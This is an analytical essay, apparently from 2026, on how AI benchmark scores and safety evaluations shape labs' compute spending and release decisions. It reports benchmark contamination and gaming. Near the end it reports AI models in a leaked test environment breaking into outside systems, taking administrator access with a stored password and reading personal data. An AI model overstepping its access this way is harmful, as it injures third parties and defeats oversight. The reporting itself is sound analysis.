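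A buyer or investor can't see how many versions a company tested and discarded. In September 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, published rules that allow companies to test multiple unreleased versions but label a score as preliminary until the released model has collected enough fresh votes. An outsider can wait for the label to disappear and check that the listed version is the one on sale. Fresh votes remove the luck involved in picking the best-scoring version, but they don't show whether a company has tuned its model to please Arena's voters. To find that out, a buyer would have to try the model on the buyer's own work.

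### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up test of how well models fix bugs in public software, became a standard part of model launches. OpenAI, which had created the cleaned-up version, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and leaked answers as the reasons.

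OpenAI asked experienced engineers to examine 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems. In one, the checking program required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair under any other name would fail. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%. A score well above that suggests the model used details it could not have worked out from the description.

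GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new setting that was not explicitly requested in the description, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the setting from the software's release notes. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6 points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, and earlier models may have solved some of them too, but memory could account for a large part of the apparent progress over those six months.

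OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some problems. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's identification number. The leak may not have been deliberate, because the problems come from public software that many companies use for training.

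OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder leaks. The company doesn't seem to have gained much from the change, though such a recommendation may be an attempt to escape a bad result. By June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the new benchmark by more than ten points. Epoch AI also labels the old benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, and reports there that it substantially upgraded its testing software in February 2026, which could change a score even if the model stayed the same.

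Outsiders with technical staff can detect this kind of inflation. They can question a model about a benchmark, as OpenAI did, though a model that fails to recite an answer may still have learned from it. For a software company, testing the model on bugs in its own private code is simpler and more useful. An investor without such code has only rough clues, such as the gap between GPT-5.2's scores of 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 55.6% on SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Pro is also harder, so the gap doesn't show how much leaked answers raised the Verified score.

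### Who pays for the benchmark

A company can also gain an advantage before anyone runs the test. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI disclosed the funding on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and kept a separate set of problems to check for such training.

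No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, but it was a different version from the preview, and the test used a different set of problems and probably less compute. Investors could not have known about the funding in November 2024, when even some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know. After the disclosure, anyone could take the funding into account, but nobody outside OpenAI and Epoch AI could verify how OpenAI had used the problems.

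Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model the incentive to influence a benchmark. They write the weight of question j in the final score as

w(j) = w0(j) + λ · ℓ · a(j)

Here w0(j) is the weight the question would have without influence, ℓ is the company's effort to influence the design, and λ is how easily the designers give way. The term a(j) indicates whether the question suits the company's strengths. The company's payoff is

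R(s) − C − κ(ℓ)

where R(s) is what a score of s is worth to it, C is the cost of improving the model and tuning it for the benchmark, and κ(ℓ) is the cost of exerting influence.

Suppose a benchmark gives equal weight to coding and science. Larkfield's model scores 90% on coding and 60% on science, and a rival's scores 70% and 80%, so both average 75%. If Larkfield persuades the designers to give coding 60% of the weight, it scores 78% and the rival 74%, although neither model has changed. Larkfield would pay up to $3 million for this change if each point is worth $1 million to it, and up to $30 million if each point is worth $10 million. Esposito and Zhang's general result is that the incentive to influence a benchmark's design grows with the money attached to scores and with the designers' openness to influence.

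The same model covers a company that doesn't change the weights but influences which questions the designers include, or when they retire a benchmark. The argument is theoretical, and Esposito and Zhang don't measure how often companies do this or how much they gain. Their data come from more than 1,000 professionals who do paid work on AI training and evaluation. People working on the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than those working on the easiest quarter. That helps to explain why a benchmark maker might accept a laboratory's money, since hard questions need expensive experts and the maker captures only part of the value of a good test.

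Designers can favor some models without meaning to. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) criticizes Humanity's Last Exam for keeping only questions that a chosen group of models had failed. Suppose two equally good models can each answer half of all candidate questions, and their successes are unrelated. If the designers keep only the questions that the first model fails, it scores close to zero and the second scores 50%. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so the actual distortion is smaller. The distortion affects comparisons between the original group and later models much more than comparisons among later models.

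Buyers and investors can check who paid for a benchmark, if its makers disclose it, and how the designers chose the questions. Esposito and Zhang recommend publishing how questions are chosen but keeping current questions secret, because published questions end up in training data. Outsiders can also compare results across benchmarks with different funders. Scores on different benchmarks usually rise and fall together, so a model that leads only on a test its developer paid for would stand out. A small advantage, such as the three points in Larkfield's example, would be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between tests.

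## What goes wrong when spending relies on scores

A score can mislead the people who plan spending even when nobody has inflated it. SWE-bench, for example, checks only whether a model's fix passes automated tests. A company that pays for fixes also needs its engineers to accept the code and the whole process to take less of their time. A laboratory that treats the score as a measure of useful work may expect too much revenue and buy too much compute, while one that dismisses the score may buy too little.

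### Code that passes tests and code that engineers accept

METR (2026) measured the first gap by recruiting four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project. They came from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, and their reviews covered 95 of its 500 problems. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, nearly all of which had passed the automatic tests. METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged into their code, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

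The maintainers accepted 68% of those human changes, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%, which would turn a rate of 34% into 50%. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores on average, so a model that scored 60% would typically have an adjusted acceptance rate of about 36%. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't fix the reported problem.

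A better score didn't always mean more usable code. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on 60 of the 95 problems, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share of changes that maintainers would accept barely rose. Maintainers rejected many of the newer model's additional working repairs for poor style.

These results are now dated, because the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. METR also gave the models one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would revise the work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the rejected changes. Acceptance seemed to be rising about 10 points a year more slowly than scores, but that difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the leading models.

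A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, includes the maintainer's standards in the score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, released in June 2026. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. Some of their criteria are "blockers", which a change must meet before they would merge it, and a solution that fails one scores zero. If a solution meets all the blockers, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including style and readability.

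One task asked for a single function that printed all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. Users would have seen the same text, but a later change to the function would have affected only the first line. This violated a blocking requirement. On the 50 hardest tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, the best result at the time.

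In October, Cognition released *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which has more projects, larger changes and stricter criteria than its predecessor. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one place, the model must also fix the same bug in similar code. Cognition ran eight models on both versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
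| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the new version. These figures are not acceptance rates, because a solution can clear every blocker and still lose marks for style. At least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's attempts must therefore have been good enough to merge. The tasks are also much harder than the average bug report.

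Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3 by about 10 points on the older version and 28 on the newer one. A company that saw only the older scores might choose Kimi K3, the cheaper model, and a laboratory that saw only the newer ones might expect customers to pay a large premium for Opus 5.5.

Some buyers avoid the problem by writing their own test. *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes one that the data company Snowflake built from 65 code changes its engineers had already merged. Snowflake's main code base has 63,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 in each SWE-bench project. The best agent, Snowflake's own, solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three tries. Agents passed 80% of attempts when a task involved only Java, but 55% when it involved both Java and C++. Snowflake graded the attempts with automatic tests, so the results don't show how much of the code its engineers would have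 accepted.

### How much time AI saves

Even when an AI model can produce code that a maintainer would accept, getting it may take longer than writing it by hand. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Over 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The result surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models could then solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. This is a small example of benchmark scores leading informed people to a wrong forecast.

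That result is out of date too. METR (2026) repeated the trial, starting in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so the most enthusiastic stayed out of the study, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back some tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do slow work by hand.

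More recent evidence comes from the laboratories' own code. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the researchers' total output. He assumes that each line of code is as good and concise as before, which the merge study gives some reason to doubt. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. It used three AI models to estimate those hours.

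### The same models on two measures

A forecaster's choice of what to measure can also reverse the case for buying more compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary developers who start level in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. One triples its investment in training compute every year, while the other keeps its spending constant. Each year, both benefit from better chips, which provide about 1.36 times as much computing per dollar, and from better algorithms and data, which make each unit of computing about 2.8 times as effective.

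The growing developer's effective compute therefore rises about 11.4-fold a year, and the other's about 3.8-fold. At these rates, the second developer takes ten years to reach the level its rival reached in five and a half.

Fogelson and colleagues then apply METR's 50% time horizons and assume that the growing developer's horizon doubles every seven months. Their constants give these results for March of each year.

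| Year | Horizon, growing budget | Horizon, fixed budget | Success on one-hour tasks, growing budget | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.1 hours | 0.4 hours | 51% | 29% |
| 2027 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 2029 | 123 hours | 4.9 hours | 98% | 80% |
| 2031 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | Over 99% | 92% |
| 2033 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | Over 99% | 97% |

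The gap between the two models' time horizons keeps growing, but the gap in their success on one-hour tasks is widest in 2026, at about 34 points, and falls below three by 2033. A customer who checks an agent's work every hour would have less reason each year to pay for the more expensive model, while one who wants to hand over months of work would have more. A laboratory that sized its contracts by the time horizon but sold mostly to customers who check hourly would have bought far too much compute.

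This happens because a percentage has a ceiling, so both developers eventually get close to 100%, however much more one of them spends. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap lasts unless the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Very few measures grow that slowly, since squaring compute raises the logarithm of its logarithm by only about 0.69.

A small rise in a benchmark score can also matter to customers. A rise from 98% to 99% looks trivial on a leaderboard, but a customer who corrects mistakes by hand would have half as many to correct. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. Whether the gain justifies that compute depends on how much mistakes cost the customer, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

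The figures are stylised, and Fogelson and colleagues don't offer them as forecasts. The real frontier has already moved faster than the assumed trend, which gives a time horizon of about three hours for February 2026, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12. The calculation also assumes that the developer with the fixed budget shares in all progress on algorithms. It would catch up more slowly if leading laboratories kept their best methods secret. The calculation leaves out cases where the top-ranked model wins the whole contract, so that even a tiny lead has value. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that revenue is an especially important measure of AI capability, because continued investment depends on it.

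### From a wrong forecast to an unpaid bill

An overestimate becomes expensive once somebody signs a contract based on it. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical laboratory, has a model that scores 60% on a programming benchmark, and its planners assume customers can use 60% of the model's work. They forecast revenue of $10 billion a year and sign a five-year contract for $5 billion of compute a year. Customers then find that only 36% of the work is usable, as in METR's merge study. If revenue falls in proportion, to $6 billion, Larkfield must still pay its supplier the full $25 billion over the five years, which leaves $1 billion a year for everything else instead of the expected $5 billion.

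Revenue may not fall in proportion. A repair that needs an hour of correction can still save an engineer a day, so customers might pay almost as much as before. They can also switch entirely to a rival whose model needs less correction.

Anthropic owes suppliers for most of its capacity whether or not it uses it, while its customers are much freer to leave. Kahn reports that businesses paying by usage brought in $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Much of the revenue comes from contracts with no long-term commitment, which let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic warns in its share-sale filing that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments.

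Anthropic's revenue growth has been very hard to predict. The Irish Times (2026) cites a calculation by the former Wall Street analyst Henry Blodget that revenue grew 88% in February 2026 and only 4% in September. Small changes in the monthly rate matter a great deal for a contract that runs for years. If Anthropic took in $5.7 billion in September, about a third of its revenue for the quarter, and revenue then grew 4% every month, it would take in about $160 billion in 2028. At 5% a month it would take in about $198 billion, close to what the company expects. A planner who raised the monthly rate from 4% to 5% because of a strong test result would therefore add $38 billion to the forecast for that year.

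The public accounts of Anthropic's contracts don't describe a mistake of this kind, and its planners can see sales figures, which are much more informative than any benchmark. The risk is greater for lenders and shareholders, who have less of that information.

### Official warnings about AI debt

Central bankers have become more concerned about who would bear the losses. In December 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with companies raising about half of it from outside, mostly as debt. The Bank warned that if share prices fell sharply, losses on that lending could spread the damage. TVN24's *Wielki bank obawia się bańki i ostrzega przed "gwałtowną korektą"*, a Polish news article about the warning, names the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD among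 the institutions that had already raised similar concerns.

By July 2026 borrowing had accelerated. In that month's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank called the earnings forecasts behind AI share prices "highly uncertain" and said that the debt was becoming more complex and less transparent. It found little evidence so far that AI companies were crowding other borrowers out of the market.

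The Bank's Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject in September. The Tribune's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks* reports that companies had issued about $450 billion of AI-related debt by early that month, more than twice the total for all of 2025. JP Morgan analysts expected debt to finance about $4.1 trillion of AI capital expenditure between 2026 and 2030. The committee also noted that AI and semiconductor shares fell sharply in July, which forced some investors who had bought them with borrowed money to sell.

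In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a supplier invests in a laboratory that spends the money on the supplier's chips or data centres. If the laboratory fails, the supplier loses both its investment and its customer.

The Bank of England was particularly concerned about the hyperscalers, the handful of technology companies that run the largest data centres. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that their AI-related exposure had passed $4 trillion. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank also expected them to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings.

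The ratings agency Moody's has counted $2.8 trillion in commitments that don't appear as debt in the accounts of the five largest hyperscalers, The Irish Times reports. For example, a company that promises to rent a data centre for 15 years once it is ready may show no debt until then, although it is already committed to paying. Adding Anthropic's commitments of roughly $900 billion would count some data centres twice, because a hyperscaler may owe rent on a building to its owner while Anthropic owes the hyperscaler for the machines inside.

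These warnings are mostly about earnings, but they also apply to test results. According to The Tribune, the committee thought worries about the pace of AI development or adoption could cause share prices to drop sharply. Investors judge the pace of development partly from evaluations such as METR's chart, so a year without progress on that chart could raise borrowing costs even if sales held up. A single failure could also raise them, because trouble at one company can make lenders warier of similar projects. Business Standard reports that some private lenders were already becoming choosier about data centres in November.

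The damage was modest at the time. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that major share indices fell by about 4% to 6% over three months, largely because of doubts about AI companies, and that other markets were little affected.

### Buying too little

A score can also make a model look less useful than it is. Coding benchmarks often allow only $1 to $10 of computing per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR that allows far more. Models rebuild existing programs without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a genetics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and the researchers estimate that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks overall, but no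 model solved any of the largest ones, including one that a model worked on for 19 days at a cost of $2,600. The original programs are public, so memorization may have helped the models.

Old evidence causes the same error. An investor who still believed in early 2026 that AI slowed programmers by 19% would have had good reason not to finance more capacity. But Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled between February and May, largely because of its coding agent.

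To compare the costs of the two errors, suppose again that a block of capacity costs Larkfield $1 billion a year and earns $2.08 billion if customers need it. Amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Blocks ordered | Blocks needed | Revenue less compute | With a correct order | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | −2.92 | 1.08 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.08 | 5.40 | 4.32 |

Ordering too little costs Larkfield slightly more here than ordering too much, but the company stays profitable. If it orders too much, it has to find $2.92 billion in cash, and it may go bankrupt if it can't borrow the money. Lenders don't share in the extra profit from a good year, so they have good reason to worry more about Larkfield ordering too much.

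The comparison also depends on how long each loss lasts. If demand grows quickly, the spare blocks fill up within a year or two and the loss ends. If it doesn't, Larkfield pays for them until the contract runs out. A laboratory that ordered too little may never win back the customers it turns away, since most firms send nearly all their work to one model.

Buying too little compute also harms people outside the laboratory. When Anthropic ran short of capacity, some customers paid more or did without. These losses are harder to see than an empty data centre, and central banks do not publish estimates of them.

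### Revenue has grown faster than many people expected

Optimists can reply that demand has so far justified the spending. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier, while the cost of running its models for customers rose only 2.35 times. The Irish Times reported that Anthropic's profit margins and cash flow were notably stronger than most analysts had expected. People who thought in 2025 that laboratories were buying too much compute were wrong about the capacity Anthropic received in early 2026, because the company had, if anything, ordered too little.

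This is weaker evidence about laboratories' current orders, which are much larger. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion on its commitments, nearly all for compute, in the year to September 2027. If its revenue grew 4% a month from $5.7 billion in September 2026, it would take in about $89 billion over that year, or $1.26 for each dollar due. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute and still made an operating loss. At 10% growth a month, it would take in about $134 billion, or $1.90 for each dollar due. Either rate is plausible, since Anthropic's monthly growth has varied between 4% and 88% within a single year.

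Fast growth also does not show that benchmark scores were a good guide to revenue. A laboratory could have forecast the scores of its 2026 models perfectly and still failed to predict the surge in sales, which the Irish Times attributes to Claude Code, a product that met a particular need. The newspaper notes that Anthropic and its rivals are still looking for an equally large market outside programming.

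Price cuts make future revenue harder to forecast. To reassure investors, Anthropic pointed out that its quarterly revenue growth rose from 48% to 132% after it cut the price of a model launched in November 2025. The Irish Times doubts that this still applies, because cheaper models have improved rapidly since then. If customers can get good enough work from a rival for less, Anthropic may have to cut its own prices to keep them, while its payments for compute stay the same.

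## Safety evaluations that delay training or release

A test result can also lead a laboratory to delay training or release. Leading developers have published capability thresholds, such as the ability to give an amateur real help with a biological weapon, and have said what they will do when a model reaches one. They may add safeguards, restrict who can use the model, or delay training the next one. A restricted release reduces the need for inference compute, and a delayed run frees chips for other work, but neither reduces what the laboratory owes under contracts it has already signed.

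### From a threshold to a delay

Suppose that Larkfield, worried about cyberattacks, collects 50 exercises in which a model has to break into a simulated company network. It decides that a model able to complete 30 of them needs stronger protection against misuse before release. It also sets a warning line at 20, because safeguards take months to build and models improve between rounds of tests. When a new model completes 23, Larkfield starts building the safeguards. When a later version completes 31, Larkfield limits access until the safeguards are ready. If that version had completed only 12, Larkfield would have gone ahead with the release, so the result drove the decision.

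Larkfield has an incentive to score low on safety evaluations, unlike on leaderboards, because a low score lets it sell the model sooner. It could get a low score without falsifying results by allowing the model few tokens during testing, which can hide much of what the model can do. A developer that tests this way may release a model whose capabilities already exceed the threshold.

### Whether company rules limit training compute

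Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not used these thresholds to cap training compute. Anthropic came close in 2023, when the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026. In its share-sale filing, as thezvi reads it, Anthropic agrees to let in outside evaluators but treats slowing down as something the whole industry must do together.

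The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two capability levels. Models at the "High" level needed safeguards before release. Models at the "Critical" level, such as one that could fully automate AI research, also needed them during development, and OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified them. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework tied its thresholds to protection against theft and a review before release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also covered large-scale use inside the company.

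A threshold can therefore stop a training run at OpenAI, but only at a much higher level of model ability than the one that restricts a release.

Amodei wants the law to go further and block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers this to caps on compute and would let a qualified agency set the thresholds, for which he proposes no values.

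The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers caps on the compute that companies use for AI research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), one of its forecasters, thinks disputed judgement calls about blocking a model are unavoidable, given the state of risk assessment. A cap would need far fewer of them, because an inspector can count chips. Test results would also be largely irrelevant to how much a laboratory may spend on research under a cap, whereas they would be decisive under Amodei's plan.

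### Releases held back in 2026

The clearest case of a capability result delaying a product is Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software, so Anthropic first gave it only to selected organisations that could use it for defence. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, reports that Amodei said the hold lasted from February to June and thought it had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A typical lead on Epoch AI's index lasts about seven weeks, so a four-month hold could use up all of it.

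If Anthropic's best model had scored lower on hacking evaluations, the company would very probably have made it generally available sooner. It is much less clear that lower scores would have increased spending on compute. Anthropic was already short of chips that spring, and its sales grew very quickly while it held the model back.

Anthropic has since found a cheaper way to restrict a model, by selling most of its abilities to everyone and withholding only the riskiest from general release. Observer reports that Anthropic released two variants of one model on November 9, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and limited Mythos to organisations it vets through programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research.

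OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.5 after government testing. This order of events suggests that the testing was a condition of the release, but it doesn't show whether a worse result would have prevented it.

OpenAI later halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to the September 28 entry in a list of the year's incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior. The researchers seem to have been worried about what the model did without permission, which a capability threshold doesn't measure. By November OpenAI was selling the next version.

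Model behavior has also interrupted training. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated wire story, says that OpenAI paused some training earlier in the year after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. At Anthropic, an error in cybersecurity tests left the test environment connected to the internet, and four models got into outside computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. When one of them could not complete a task, it found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and read someone's personal data.

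Anthropic then suspended some of these tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. This is good evidence that testing can change how a laboratory uses its training compute, though the change followed an accident during a test rather than a score.

### The delayed pretraining run

Anthropic's largest delay moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation from his essay of November 30. Anthropic had decided that these models required a higher standard of alignment (making a model act as its developers intend) and security than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that neither a safety or security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the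 decision.

Anthropic had already told investors in its October 26 filing that it had delayed pretraining for more than a month to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and other intellectual property from theft. By November 30 it had added alignment as a reason and said the delay was at least six weeks. It may have lengthened the delay between those dates or only described it more fully.

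The public record contains no test result that caused the delay. Amodei describes a gap in safeguards, which a company can find by auditing its computer security without testing any model. Diario TI reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. But a company needs a higher standard only if it expects a more dangerous model, and it must base that expectation partly on evaluations of the models it already has. If Anthropic had expected only modest progress, it might have kept the November date.

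### METR's assessment and Anthropic's threshold

The most relevant evaluation is METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, and published its findings on November 5. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

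Staff who used the strongest internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Their output and the rate of progress are different quantities, so both numbers can be right, but the gap between them is a good reason not to base a threshold on people's estimates of their own speedup.

Anthropic at first relied partly on a staff survey. In May METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research and judged its conclusion inadequately supported. Among other problems, METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions.

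According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its best estimate was just below two, and it thought exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

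No test available to METR or Anthropic can distinguish 1.97 from 2. With an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, a company could honestly say it is under the threshold while an outsider honestly says it is over. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment together with the company's policy and thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed.

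Anthropic's threshold can also be met if the company expects the acceleration but has not yet observed it. On November 10, in an amendment to its filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold on that basis, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying TechCrunch, describes the same disclosure more cautiously, saying the company may soon reach the threshold. Anthropic also admitted that it had not always noticed acceleration promptly.

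Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. That worry is reasonable, but without the evidence the public has to trust two organisations about a threshold that could one day justify stopping a training run.

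Anthropic disclosed the pretraining delay before METR's publication and the November 10 statement, so neither can have caused it. Earlier findings could have contributed, because METR had been working inside the company since about late August and McCandlish said many of its conclusions matched his own.

The 14-day wait is a better candidate. Amodei announced it on November 30, and it addresses what METR measured. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research into making later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security work. Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, so he might have announced the wait regardless of what METR found.

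### What the delay did to spending

Anthropic did not visibly cut any compute commitment. Its total commitments rose by $5.5 billion between the filings of November 2 and November 10, after it had disclosed the delay. Observer also mentions a $3.4 billion deal for gas-fired generators, reached in late September according to the Financial Times, but Reuters could not verify the deal. Any contract changed since November 30 would appear only in the company's later reports to shareholders.

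A cut in compute spending would have been surprising, because Anthropic's contracts require it to pay for compute even if it delays a run. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, or roughly $4.6 billion in six weeks. If development took 73% of that, which is a minimum, and the delayed run would have used 10% to 30% of development compute, the delay freed compute worth $0.3 billion to $1 billion. Anthropic can give this compute to researchers or customers, and Amodei has not stopped smaller-scale research. The delay changed the timing and use of compute, but probably not the amount.

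The six-week delay may also have done little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median postponement of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay, and thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The model assumes that research continues during the delay, so staff can keep improving training methods and existing models, and a run that starts in January can use the improved methods.

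The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic continued it, because it would apply to every new model. If each model let researchers work twice as fast as the last, then during a two-week wait they would do only what the new model would have let them do in one week. They would lose a week per model, or four weeks over four models. Lifland's more detailed estimate is that waiting throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

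METR's result could even increase spending, because if AI tools account for most of the faster progress, a laboratory has a strong reason to buy more inference compute for its own researchers. In thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI, and this is the company's core business plan.

### Costly commitment or marginal gesture

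Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead to act on its mission. For example, he said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe. He regards six weeks as very substantial when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

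Anthropic's delay involves some sacrifices that are hard to dismiss. Diario TI reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and that more than 100 others are to follow, including leaders of capabilities research. Anthropic also warned investors, in a document over which it can be sued, that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks these moves show that the delay is more than a gesture. Another asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway.

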